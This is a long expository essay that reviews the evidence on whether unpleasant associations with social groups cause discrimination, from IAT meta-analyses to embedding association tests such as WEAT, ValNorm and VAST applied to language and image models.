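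People mostly hire, lend and mark exams to achieve some further goal. An employer who wants a roof repaired may hire a roofer he dislikes if he thinks she will do it well. Feelings may therefore matter less in such decisions than the average across all 57 studies suggests, and more when people choose friends or neighbours. The small experiments by Amodio and Devine fit this pattern, since dislike correlated with where students sat, while stereotypes correlated with how well they expected a partner to do in an exam.

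### Unpleasant emotions with different consequences

The finding about emotional prejudice concerns specific emotions rather than valence alone. Anger, fear, contempt and envy are all unpleasant, but they lead people to do different things. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick based the BIAS map (Behaviors from Intergroup Affect and Stereotypes) on this idea in 2007, adding behaviour to the stereotype content model. As Görzig and Ryan (2022) explain in *The different faces of mental illness stigma*, people can help or harm a group actively, by protecting or attacking its members, or passively, by cooperating with or excluding them. Seeing a group as warm leads people to help it actively, while seeing it as cold leads to active harm. Perceived competence has the same effect on passive help and harm. In each case an emotion connects the stereotype to the behaviour.

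| How people see the group | Emotion | Active behaviour | Passive behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Admiration | Help, protect | Cooperate, associate |
| Warm but incompetent | Pity | Help, protect | Exclude, demean |
| Cold but competent | Envy | Fight, attack | Cooperate, associate |
| Cold and incompetent | Contempt | Fight, attack | Exclude, demean |

Pity and envy each lead to both good and bad treatment. For example, people who shop at an envied minority's stores may also smash the windows during a riot.

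Görzig and Ryan tested the map on 60 people at a British shopping centre. Each answered questions about people with schizophrenia, people with Alzheimer's disease or the average mentally healthy person. The patterns of stereotypes, emotions and behaviour differed among the three, and emotions accounted for most of the association between stereotypes and behaviour. But each condition had only 20 people, and they reported how society views and treats these groups, so the results show how shoppers think other people behave, which may differ from how people actually behave.

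*(Bad) Feelings about Meeting Them?* (Kauff, Asbrock and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence from a survey of 1,587 non-immigrant Germans. Respondents who generally felt angry at foreigners living in Germany were more inclined to behave aggressively toward them, and those who felt afraid were more inclined to avoid them. These are still only self-reported inclinations, but they come from a national sample and concern a real minority.

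A valence score cannot distinguish fear from anger, so it would not show whether a group was more likely to face violence or isolation. A simple good–bad score also may not predict discrimination as well as the emotions Talaska and colleagues studied.

### What IAT scores predict

An attitude IAT measures simple good–bad associations, so studies that compare its scores with behaviour test the role of valence more directly. In 2009 Greenwald and three colleagues pooled 122 studies on topics from drug use to shopping. They concluded that the IAT predicted people's behaviour toward other races better than what people said about their own attitudes. This mattered outside psychology because expert witnesses were already citing the IAT in American employment cases.

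Oswald and colleagues challenged this conclusion. They examined only studies of race and ethnicity and sorted the outcomes into six types, including body language, ratings of other people and views on policy. IAT scores poorly predicted every type except brain activity, which does not affect how anyone is treated. The scores did no better than simple direct questions.

Oswald and colleagues also suggest why the earlier analysis had found that the IAT predicted behaviour better than direct questions did. It averaged all the outcomes within each study, which could hide large differences among them. The direct questions in those studies also correlated with behaviour at only 0.12, less than half the correlation that Talaska and colleagues found. If the questions had predicted behaviour as well as they did elsewhere, the IAT would not have been the better predictor.

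In 2019, Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues published a much larger meta-analysis, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, covering 217 research reports and 36,071 people. The average correlation between implicit measures (IATs and their variants) and behaviour was 0.10. When they put implicit measures and direct questions into one model and allowed for random error in both, each predicted behaviour independently of the other, with coefficients of 0.14 for implicit measures and 0.11 for direct questions. Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Greenwald, who helped invent the IAT, is an author of the larger analysis, and three of the critics were consultants to a company that provides services on legal uses of research into prejudice.

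The larger analysis also compared measures of attitudes with measures of stereotypes. The table shows their average correlations with behaviour.

| Type of measure | Attitudes | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit measures | 0.096 | 0.098 |
| Direct questions | 0.146 | 0.083 |

When people were asked directly, their attitudes predicted behaviour nearly twice as well as their stereotypes did, which agrees with Talaska and colleagues. On implicit measures such as the IAT, good–bad associations predicted behaviour no better than stereotypes did. This weakens the argument that valence is the more dangerous kind of association, because the embedding tests that researchers apply to language models are based on the IAT.

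Results vary widely around these averages. Kurdi and colleagues estimate that the true correlation in a new study could easily be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.32. The average was −0.05 for decisions about dividing up resources, which most closely resemble allocative harm. That figure is uncertain, because resource allocation was one of four types of behaviour without a significant correlation, and three of the four had fewer than ten studies each.

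Most of the individual studies were also far too small. Half had 40 participants or fewer, and a study of 40 people can reliably detect only correlations above about 0.43. Kurdi and colleagues write that many of the studies should never have been done.

They argue that better methods reveal a stronger link. The correlation averaged 0.37 in 13 studies that set out to test the link, used a standard IAT or a similar test, paired the groups with true opposites, compared people's treatment of two groups and chose an outcome that closely matched the test. It averaged 0.02 in six studies that did poorly on these criteria.

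The higher figure is open to doubt. Kurdi and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may have described the link as their main interest only after finding one. The effect of matching the test to the outcome was significant when the coders knew the studies' results, but not when a coder rated the match without knowing them. The 13 studies may still be better than the rest, but the analysts identified the criteria partly by seeing which features went with larger correlations.

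Later experiments support the idea that the match matters. Kurdi, Carroll and Banaji (2021), in *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*, made an IAT with drawings of the same dark-skinned women with straight or curly hair. White Americans associated straight hair with pleasant words (d = 0.71 in the first study). Participants also read about a real legal case over discrimination against a Black woman over her hair. Those with a stronger preference for straight hair supported her less, even after the researchers controlled for their answers to direct questions and their scores on an ordinary race IAT. The participants were volunteers giving opinions on a website, so the result doesn't show whether they would discriminate themselves.

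### Weak tests and small effects

A correlation of 0.10 could reflect a weak link or a stronger one that poor measurement hides. Statisticians relate the two with a simple formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the behaviour measure)

Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often estimate it by giving the same test twice and correlating the scores. Replication Index's *defund implicit bias research* (2020) reports that in the largest study to repeat IATs within a few days, the scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.30. Suppose that the IAT has a reliability of 0.25, that the measure of behaviour has a reliability of 0.64 and that the true correlation is 0.30. The observed correlation would be

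0.30 × √(0.25 × 0.64) = 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12

So the low average does not rule out a moderate effect of dislike on behaviour.

Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, thinks that better measurement would not make the IAT much more useful for predicting behaviour. On this view, even a perfectly reliable IAT would explain only about 2% (0.14 squared) of the differences in behaviour beyond what direct questions explain. Schimmack also objects that the 2019 meta-analysis did not correct for journals' preference for positive results and included outcomes that are not social behaviour, such as a brain-scanning study of 12 people. The first objection is fairly weak, because the analysts checked for this preference and found that correlations were, if anything, larger in unpublished studies.

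Schimmack mainly argues that the IAT and direct questions measure mostly the same attitude, and that the IAT measures it with more error. If so, psychologists have little evidence of hidden attitudes that people cannot report, but dislike could still cause harm. When Schimmack reanalyzed one dataset and tried to remove measurement error, people's reported racial attitudes were strongly related to how much contact they had with the other group (a coefficient of −0.49), and the IAT added nothing significant. This does not establish that dislike reduces contact, because contact can also reduce dislike.

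In their 2019 meta-analysis, Kurdi and colleagues argue that small correlations can still have large consequences. They imagine an equally qualified man and woman applying for each of 5.7 million American job openings. They calculate that if implicit gender bias correlated at 0.10 with hiring decisions, men would get 3.36 million of the jobs (59%) and women would get 2.34 million.

This calculation overstates the effect because a correlation between employers' bias and their decisions describes the difference between more biased and less biased employers. If the less biased half chose men and women equally often and the more biased half chose men 59% of the time, men would get about 54.5% of the jobs, or 3.1 million. Women would still get about half a million fewer jobs than men, so the general point holds.

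Correlations are often larger when researchers compare places rather than people. The 2019 meta-analysis cites work in which police used lethal force against African Americans more often in American regions with higher average implicit race bias. Average scores may be more informative because the errors of individual tests cancel out. But regions also differ in many other ways, including poverty, policing and the size of their Black population, and any of these could affect both the scores and the use of lethal force.

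### Changing the association to see if behaviour changes

Experiments can test whether unpleasant associations cause discrimination or are only correlated with it. If they cause it, weakening them should reduce it. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) pooled 492 studies that tried to change scores on IATs and similar tasks, with 87,418 participants in total. About 64% of the samples came from studies of relations between groups, and others concerned health or clinical problems.

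The researchers sorted the procedures by how they were supposed to work. Some tried to weaken an association directly, others gave people a goal such as avoiding bias, and others put people in a particular mood. The researchers used network meta-analysis, which can compare two procedures that no study has tested side by side, as long as other studies have compared each of them with a third.

Implicit scores changed only slightly. Compared with a neutral procedure, directly weakening associations lowered them by 0.23 standard deviations, and giving people a goal that countered the bias lowered them by 0.29. Tiring people mentally raised them by 0.24. Inducing moods had no clear effect. People's answers to direct questions changed less than their implicit scores, and changes in their behaviour were trivial. The changes in implicit scores did not explain the changes in answers or behaviour.

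Forscher argues in Neuroscience News' *Research questions link between unconscious bias and behavior* that policymakers should not rely on this research in its current state, and that implicit bias may not strongly affect behaviour. The evidence counts heavily against training courses that promise to reduce discrimination by improving people's IAT scores, but it gives weaker support to the claim that dislike has no effect.

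One reason is that any effect on behaviour may be too small to detect easily. If the whole correlation of 0.10 between implicit scores and behaviour were causal, a procedure that lowered scores by 0.25 standard deviations would change behaviour by 0.025 standard deviations (0.25 × 0.10). An experiment would need about 25,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. The meta-analysis had 87,418 people in total, and only about a sixth of the samples included any measure of behaviour. Its results are equally consistent with a small causal effect and with none, but they make a large one unlikely.

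The procedures may also have changed scores without changing how people felt. About 84% of the samples had a single session with no test beforehand, and only 3% had intensive procedures over several sessions. Ten minutes at a computer is unlikely to undo a dislike held since childhood. A person who has just seen a series of admirable Black people may show less bias on the next race IAT because those people are still on their mind, even though their feelings haven't changed.

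Health and clinical studies were more likely than others to measure behaviour, so the meta-analysis's evidence on behaviour is also less relevant to discrimination than the size of the analysis suggests. In Neuroscience News' *Change the bias, change the behavior?*, Lai says that the analysis drew mainly on brief interventions with university students and that carefully controlled studies are needed to distinguish between the possible explanations.

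### Favouring one's own group

Some discrimination may not involve dislike. In 2014 Anthony Greenwald and Thomas Pettigrew argued that favouritism toward one's own group probably causes more discrimination in the United States today than hostility toward other groups does. Hostility explains lynchings and hate crimes, but most unequal treatment is less dramatic. People may think they are being kind when they recommend their friends for jobs, give a familiar sort of applicant the benefit of the doubt, or put in extra effort for someone who reminds them of themselves.

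Suppose that a bank manager applies the lending rules correctly but sometimes waives them for people from his own church. A hundred church members and a hundred outsiders apply with incomes just below the required level, and he approves 20 of the church members and none of the outsiders. He followed the rules when he refused the outsiders, and he may wish them well, but people with the same income had different chances of a loan. If the bank has limited money to lend, these loans also leave less for everyone else.

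This is still discrimination, and it reflects a valence bias even though the manager doesn't find the outsiders unpleasant. IAT scores are relative, so he could get the same score as someone who feels neutral toward their own group and hates the other.

The 2019 meta-analysis by Kurdi and colleagues offers a rough check on whether favouritism or hostility matters more. Implicit measures correlated at 0.085 with the treatment of stigmatised groups and at 0.051 with the treatment of other groups. If IAT scores mostly reflected favouritism, they should best predict how people treat the favoured group, so the second correlation should be larger. The uncertainty ranges overlap, however, so this is at most a hint that hostility matters. Correlations were higher, at 0.13 to 0.15, when researchers measured the difference in how people treated the two groups, as expected, since the IAT also measures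 a difference.

Greenwald and Pettigrew could reply that such correlations miss favouritism that nearly everyone shares. If every manager at the bank did the same favours for members of the same church, they would all be discriminating, but their attitudes would not correlate with their behaviour because their behaviour would not vary. The same limitation applies to shared hostility. These studies show whether more biased people discriminate more, but they reveal little about how much discrimination a whole society's bias produces.

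When a single AI model makes decisions for many employers or lenders, a bias in the model could affect every applicant in the same way. It might therefore do a great deal of harm even if differences in bias among human decision-makers had little effect.

### Unpleasant associations that come from sympathy

Even a reliable measure of unpleasant associations may not measure dislike. The unpleasant words in the standard race IAT include "abuse", "grief" and "agony". Someone who knows a lot about slavery and police violence might quickly sort Black faces with these words for reasons unrelated to hostility.

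In *Decoupling the Conflicting Evaluative Meanings in Automatically Activated Race-Based Associations*, Allidina, Long and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility in two online studies of 265 and 626 Americans. Participants answered questions about their racial attitudes and took two IATs: a race IAT and one that paired Black and White faces with words for oppression (such as "mistreated" and "brutalized") and privilege (such as "rulers" and "powerful"). In both studies, people who more strongly associated Black faces with oppression tended to score higher on the race IAT, which researchers usually interpret as prejudice. But in the larger study, these people tended to express less prejudice when asked directly.

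Statisticians call this effect suppression, in which one variable hides part of the relationship between two others. Allidina and colleagues illustrate it with intelligence and a boring task. Intelligent people may be better at the task but also more easily bored, and boredom causes mistakes. Intelligence will therefore seem to matter less than it does unless researchers account for boredom. Here, associations with oppression hide part of the relationship, as boredom does in the example. The table shows how strongly each IAT predicted scores on a questionnaire about racism in the larger study.

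| Test | On its own | Holding the other test constant |
|---|---|---|
| Race IAT | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Oppression IAT | −0.16 | −0.23 |

Allidina and colleagues found that the race IAT predicted prejudice better once they held associations with oppression constant. These associations might also explain some of the low correlations between IAT scores and behaviour, if sympathetic people with high scores behave well and hostile people with the same scores behave badly. This is a guess, because the study measured attitudes and support for policies and movements such as affirmative action and Black Lives Matter, not behaviour.

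They also estimated race IAT scores for people who expressed no prejudice. In the larger study, the expected score was 0.22, above the customary cut-off of 0.15 for a slight preference for White people. For people who also had no association between race and oppression, it fell to 0.10, which counts as no preference. In the smaller study, it fell from 0.15 to 0.03. The researchers conclude that associations with oppression explain about half of the preference that unprejudiced people seem to show.

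That estimate may be too high. "Brutalized" is an unpleasant word and "powerful" is a fairly pleasant one, so a participant who simply disliked Black people would also find it easier to pair Black faces with oppression. Adjusting for the oppression test would then remove some real dislike along with the sympathy. The racism questionnaire also asks whether discrimination is still a problem, so people who are aware of oppression will score lower on it almost by definition. This second objection is less serious, because a separate questionnaire about open hostility gave similar results.

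Not everyone responds to oppression with sympathy. Allidina and colleagues point out that people who believe bad things happen to bad people may think worse of a group because others mistreat it. The effect of an unpleasant feeling about a group depends on how the person understands it. Lee and colleagues found in three studies that when people understood their negative feelings toward Black Americans as sympathy rather than fear, those feelings were less closely related to fear of Black Americans, and people showed less racial bias on a physiological measure.

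A high score on a test of valence is therefore ambiguous. Researchers can ask people further questions to find out whether their score reflects contempt, fear, pity or knowledge of injustice. Language models learn from histories of slavery and news reports of hate crimes as well as from racist abuse, all of which put the name of a group near unpleasant words. A model could acquire an unpleasant association from writing that is entirely sympathetic to the group. The association could still do harm. A person who knows about a group's suffering may also want to treat its members fairly, but a model could learn the association without that tendency and give them lower scores as job applicants.

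## Tests of the associations stored inside models

Researchers with access to a model's files can check whether its embeddings link social groups with unpleasant words. Most of these tests are adapted from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), but they measure cosine similarity instead of response times.

### Turning the IAT into arithmetic

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in 2017. It reuses the word lists from an IAT, such as flowers, insects, pleasant words and unpleasant words. Each flower and each insect gets a score for how much closer its embedding lies to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones:

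s(w, A, B) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

Here w is a flower or an insect, a runs through the pleasant words (list A) and b through the unpleasant words (list B). The test then compares the flowers (list X) with the insects (list Y):

d = (average s for X − average s for Y) / standard deviation of s across X and Y together

A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the difference. Researchers pool the flowers and insects, repeatedly split them at random into two lists of equal size, and recalculate the difference each time. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a bigger difference than the original lists.

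The first draft of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), applied the test to GloVe, a set of embeddings trained on about 840 billion words from the web. GloVe gives each word one fixed list of 300 numbers. The table compares the draft's results with those of the original IATs, which had 26 to 32 participants each. A positive d means the first group was more closely associated with pleasantness.

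| Groups compared | d in people | d in GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American and African American names | 1.17 | 1.41 |

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly, even though they look alike. In people, d depends on how much participants differ from each other, while in GloVe it depends on how much the words differ, because the embeddings resemble one person averaged from everyone who wrote the text. The WEAT's d also cannot go above 2, however strong the bias, because a wider gap between the two groups of words increases the standard deviation as well as the difference in means.

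The researchers also tested names from a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers and found that applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview than those with African American names. In GloVe, the European American names were closer to pleasant words than the African American names were (d = 1.50, or 1.28 with a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words). The names that led to fewer interviews therefore also have less pleasant associations in ordinary text, but the test does not show that these associations explain the employers' decisions.

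Embeddings from a different algorithm, word2vec, trained on Google News, also gave significant results on every test, so the associations are not specific to GloVe. It is less clear what they reveal about people. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the WEAT mixes explicit and implicit bias. The web contains both open abuse and careful prose that shows a slight preference, and an embedding blends them. The attitudes the WEAT finds are therefore not necessarily implicit, even though its design comes from a test of implicit attitudes.

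### Scoring one word at a time

The WEAT always compares two groups. To score a single word, researchers use the single-category version, SC-EAT (also written SC-WEAT):

d = (average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)) / standard deviation of cos(w, x) for every x in A and B

Suppose that the name of some group has similarities of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.26 to three pleasant words and 0.20, 0.24 and 0.16 to three unpleasant ones. The averages are 0.30 and 0.20, so the difference is 0.10. The sample standard deviation of all six similarities is about 0.065, so

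d = 0.10 / 0.065 ≈ 1.5

This is a very large effect by the usual convention. For the permutation test, researchers shuffle the pleasant and unpleasant words instead of the targets. Six words can be split into two lists of three in 20 ways, and only the real split gives a difference as large as 0.10, so p is 1/20, or 0.05. No lower p-value is possible with six words, which illustrates a warning in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) that a large effect size need not be highly significant.

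A large d also doesn't mean a large gap. If the similarities in the example were a hundred times closer together, they would be 0.2505, 0.2509 and 0.2501 for the pleasant words and 0.2495, 0.2499 and 0.2491 for the unpleasant ones. The difference between the two averages would be only 0.001, but the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, so d would still be 1.5. d measures how cleanly the pleasant words separate from the unpleasant ones, and even a very small difference can separate them cleanly. It doesn't show whether a difference that small would affect anything the model writes.

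*The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) adds that an effect size may partly reflect how the embeddings happen to be spread out. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Word lists of at least eight words each reduce the problem and make the permutation test more informative. The test still treats each word as separate evidence, even though "murder" and "kill" provide nearly the same evidence.

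### Which words go into the test

The standard lists have 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. The pleasant words include "love", "laughter", "diploma" and "diamond", and the unpleasant ones include "poverty", "jail" and "prison". A group whose members are often poor or in prison will therefore score badly even if everyone who writes about them is sympathetic. Knowledge of oppression creates the same ambiguity in the race IAT, but researchers can question IAT participants further, which isn't possible with embeddings.

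Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, measured how much the choice of words matters. They used word2vec embeddings in several ways to try to predict the average score on each of 95 IATs. The tests covered topics such as dogs and cats, astrology and science, and gay and straight people, and the averages came from about 200,000 completed sessions.

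| Method | Share of the differences among IATs explained |
|---|---|
| WEAT with the original IAT words | 13% |
| WEAT with half of all rated words as pleasant and half as unpleasant | 20% |
| Formula that estimates each concept's valence rating from its embedding | 26% |

A WEAT that used only the ten most pleasant and ten most unpleasant words in the ratings by Warriner and colleagues did poorly. The best method replaced word lists with a regression. Bhatia and Walasek fitted it to predict people's ratings of thousands of words from the words' embeddings, then used it to estimate a rating for each concept in an IAT.

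Even this method made mistakes. It predicted that people would prefer Pepsi to Coke, probably because "coke" is also a drug and a fuel. It also predicted that they would prefer old people to young people, the reverse of what the IAT finds. Bhatia and Walasek blame this on using a single uncommon phrase, "old people", to stand for the whole group. The method explained 55% of the differences for IATs that used words, but only 12% for those that used pictures.

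The embeddings predicted IAT scores about twice as well as they predicted answers to any direct question. Among the direct questions, they were best at predicting how participants thought their culture felt about each concept, and less good at predicting how participants themselves felt. This fits the idea that models learn groups' reputations more than writers' private feelings.

Rare words are also hard to test. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had to drop some of the African American names from the original IAT because the names seldom appeared in the text, and then dropped an equal number of European American names at random to keep the lists even. Their finding therefore covers only the more common names. An embedding built from few examples is less reliable, and people with the least common names often belong to the groups for which testing matters most.

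### Checking a model's valence against people's

Toney-Wails and Caliskan designed ValNorm to check whether a model's valence scores measure valence before they are used to judge the model's treatment of groups. It computes the SC-EAT score of every word in a list that people have rated for pleasantness, then correlates the scores with the ratings. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) report in *VAST* that the correlation reaches 0.88 for fixed word embeddings and stays high across algorithms, languages and historical periods.

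In embeddings for seven languages, valence scores for words such as "vomit" and "kindness" correlated with human ratings at 0.73 in Turkish to 0.87 in English. Associations with social groups were much less stable. The results of a test linking men with science and women with the arts varied far more among the languages than those for flowers or weapons, and in Polish the association was reversed. Most of the Polish words for sciences have feminine grammatical gender, which pulled them toward the words for women.

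A good ValNorm score shows that the method for measuring valence works, but not what it will find when researchers apply it to social groups. For example, one set of embeddings scored 0.86 even though its makers had deliberately reduced its social biases.

ValNorm suits fixed embeddings like GloVe's, but the hidden states of newer models change with the surrounding words. Wolfe and Caliskan developed the Valence-Assessing Semantics Test (VAST) to study valence in these hidden states. They chose GPT-2, a 2019 model, because it was then the latest text-generating model of its type whose files OpenAI had released. They found that three things can distort a test.

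The sentence around a word can affect the result. Researchers put each rated word into the neutral phrase "This is [word]" and into phrases that clashed with it, such as one describing a very unpleasant word as very pleasant to think of. The choice of phrase made little difference in GPT-2's early layers. By the eleventh of its 12 layers, the correlation between the model's associations and human ratings was 0.76 in the neutral phrase but only 0.55 in the clashing ones. Late layers therefore reflect the sentence as well as the word, so the result of testing a word such as "Muslim" depends partly on the sentence the researcher wrote.

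The way a model splits up uncommon words can also affect the results. GPT-2 has a single entry for a common word but assembles a rare one from fragments. The correlation for common words was 0.70 at the start of the network, while for words in fragments it peaked at 0.46, in the eighth layer. A test that compares a common first name with a rare one may therefore be comparing a word the model represents well with one it represents badly.

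The last problem is that a few entries in each word's vector in GPT-2's top layer are so large that they dominate cosine similarity, which is above 0.99 for almost any two words. For example, the vectors (100, 3) and (100, −3) have a similarity of 0.998, though their second entries are opposites. Without the first entry, the similarity is −1. When Wolfe and Caliskan removed the dominant directions from GPT-2's top layer, the correlation with human valence ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.76, and eight of ten WEAT tests showed more bias of the familiar kinds. Plain cosine similarity would therefore have understated GPT-2's bias.

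### A direction for valence

Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023), in *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, avoided the geometric problem without deleting anything. They trained a support vector classifier, a program that looks for the boundary dividing two sets of points with the widest possible gap, to separate the embeddings of the 25 pleasant words from those of the 25 unpleasant ones. The direction that crosses this boundary at a right angle runs from unpleasant to pleasant. The position of any other embedding v along that direction u is

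valence = (v · u) / (u · u)

If the direction u is (2, 1), the embedding (3, 4) has a valence of 10/5 = 2, and the embedding (1, −4) has a valence of −2/5 = −0.4. In the top layer of the model GPT-Neo, positions along the direction had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings, compared with 0.56 for the method based on cosine similarity.

They then measured how descriptions of people moved the word "person" along the direction. Each sentence contained one word from each of 12 pairs, such as young or old, affluent or destitute, and white or black, in a fixed order, and ended in "person". This gives 2¹², or 4,096, sentences. To compare "heterosexual" with "homosexual", they took the average valence of "person" in the 2,048 sentences with "heterosexual", subtracted its average in the 2,048 otherwise identical sentences with "homosexual", and divided the difference by the standard deviation across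 all 4,096. The table shows some of the results for five models released between 2019 and 2021. Positive numbers mean that "person" was more pleasant with the first word of a pair than with the second.

| Pair | ALBERT | GPT-Neo | RoBERTa | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender, transgender | 1.34 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Affluent, destitute | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.52 |
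| Heterosexual, homosexual | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| White, black | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | −0.08 |
| Male, female | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.93 | 0.01 |
| Christian, Muslim | 0.27 | −0.15 | −0.63 | 0.01 | −0.16 |

The first three pairs had the largest average effects among the social groups. All five models associated "cisgender" and "heterosexual" with pleasantness more strongly than the contrasting terms. Four showed the same bias for "affluent", while T5 showed no significant difference on class. The results for race, religion and sex differed between models. Psychologists usually find that people have more pleasant associations with women than with men, but only T5 clearly showed the same pattern.

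In another experiment on GPT-Neo, the researchers took one word from each of five pairs and arranged the words in every possible order, for every combination, which made 3,840 sentences. They examined the most pleasant tenth and the most unpleasant tenth. A word that made no difference would appear in about half the sentences in each group.

| Word | Share of most pleasant tenth | Share of most unpleasant tenth |
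|---|---|---|
| Heterosexual | 94% | 0.3% |
| Cisgender | 70% | 7% |
| Christian | 65% | 49% |
| Black | 64% | 45% |
| Female | 53% | 48% |
| Male | 47% | 52% |
| White | 36% | 55% |
| Muslim | 35% | 51% |
| Transgender | 30% | 93% |
| Homosexual | 6% | 99.7% |

Several features of the method limit what this ranking shows. Some of the words are unpleasant in themselves. "Destitute" describes a miserable condition, and the pairs left out of the table include "smart" with "stupid" and "educated" with "ignorant". Any model that understood English would rate "a stupid person" as less pleasant than "a smart person". "Homosexual" is a clinical word that many gay people avoid and that their opponents often prefer, so "gay" might have scored differently.

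Differences in word frequency are also a problem. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues tried to pair words that are about equally common in books, but "transgender" is about 20 times as common as "cisgender", and "Christian" about 14 times as common as "Muslim". The pair with the most unequal frequencies also had the largest average effect, though frequency can't fully explain this, since the same pair produced effects from 0.09 to 1.34 in different models. It may also matter that English writers often leave out "white" when they describe a white person, so "a white person" tends to appear where race is already at issue. The researchers suggest that something like this could explain GPT-Neo's slight preference for "black".

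The sentences are also unnatural, since people don't normally describe a stranger with 12 adjectives in a row. The order of the adjectives may affect the result, but testing every order would have taken about 2 trillion sentences. Many of the p-values are below 10⁻³⁰, but they are little reason for confidence in the result, because the 4,096 sentences are variations on a single sentence and each test compares just one word with one other.

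A less obvious difficulty is that the 12 effect sizes within a model compete with each other. Since every word appears equally often with every other, each pair adds the square of half its difference to the total variance in valence. These contributions can't exceed the total, and it follows that

d₁² + d₂² + … + d₁₂² ≤ 4

A model can therefore have one or two very large effects or several medium ones, but not a dozen large ones. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues note that GPT-Neo, the largest of the five models, had six effects of at least 0.5, more than any other model, and take this as support for the view that better models are more biased. But the squared effect sizes add up to about 3.5 for both GPT-Neo and RoBERTa and 3.3 for ALBERT. The three are about level by this measure, and GPT-Neo's effects are spread over more pairs. Effect sizes of this kind can rank groups within a model, but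 they are a poor guide to which model is the most biased.

### Filling in the blank

Some tests use a model's predictions instead of its embeddings. Models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, learn by predicting words that developers have hidden. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* compares the probabilities such a model assigns to different words in short templates, such as "[man or woman] likes [topic]" or "[man or woman] is interested in [topic]". This avoids the odd geometry of the embeddings, but the result still depends on the template.

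Mei, Fereidooni and Caliskan (2023) used fill-in-the-blank prompts to test many more groups in *Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Masked Language Models and Downstream Sentiment Classification Tasks*. They compared 93 stigmatised conditions, including diseases, disabilities, drug use, mental illness, minority religions and poverty, with 29 non-stigmatised ones. They took their prompts from a psychological scale that measures social rejection by asking how close a relationship people would accept with a member of a group. Across six models, negative words were about 20% more probable in the blank when the prompt mentioned a stigmatised condition.

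The study's main strength is its breadth, since most earlier tests had covered only race, gender and religion. But it also includes groups defined by conditions that are bad for the people who have them. A model that completes a sentence about someone with cancer with a sad word may be responding to the illness rather than the patient. Separating sentiment from valence toward people therefore matters more here than in a comparison of Christians with Muslims, since belonging to either religion is not a misfortune comparable to illness.

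### Images, and where the associations come from

Embedding tests also work on pictures. In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2021) replaced the word lists with sets of images and applied the same formula to two image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into an embedding. The encoders had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, without captions or labels. They still reproduced eight biases that psychologists had found in people, from the harmless preference for flowers over insects to biases about race and gender.

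A model can learn pleasant and unpleasant associations with social groups from images alone. It may learn them from what tends to appear in the same photograph, or from similarities in setting, dress and expression. However, pictures are harder to match across groups than words. If the photographs chosen for one group are darker or more cluttered than those for another, the test may measure those differences rather than associations with the groups.

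CLIP is the best-known family of encoders trained on captioned pictures, the kind that guide many image generators. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models, which covered 26 training datasets and 55 network designs. The training dataset best predicted the test results, while the network design made very little difference.

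Models trained on datasets with the most sophisticated filters also tended to be more biased. Developers often use automatic filters to remove web pictures with useless captions, aiming to improve the finished model. One possible reason for the added bias is that a filter that keeps the pictures best matching their captions will favour conventional pictures, in which people look the way captions lead one to expect. This was a comparison of existing models, so the datasets also differed in other ways that could affect bias. Still, the result fits the evidence from text, where two quite different algorithms gave similar results because both had learned from ordinary writing. It also suggests that developers who want to change these associations should examine the training data before they redesign the model.

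### Valence inside current models

Most of the models in these studies are now obsolete. Work published in 2026 has examined valence in newer models, mainly to understand how they handle emotion. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) placed 44,728 words along a valence axis inside a language model and compared their positions with Mohammad's ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence, compared with 0.23 for arousal. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) found a correlation of 0.73 for valence using GloVe, a much older set of word embeddings, and the smaller word list by Warriner and colleagues. The word lists differ, but the results suggest that GloVe already captured most of the information about valence available from isolated words.

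Researchers can test newer models, but not GloVe, by steering them, which means adding a direction to a model's hidden states while it is writing. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters scored the resulting text for valence on a ten-point scale. Text steered toward positive emotions averaged 7.29, and text steered toward negative ones averaged 1.08. Text steered toward anger was exceptionally profane. This result shows that the directions influence what the model writes, whereas a correlation with human ratings could appear even if the model didn't use the information.

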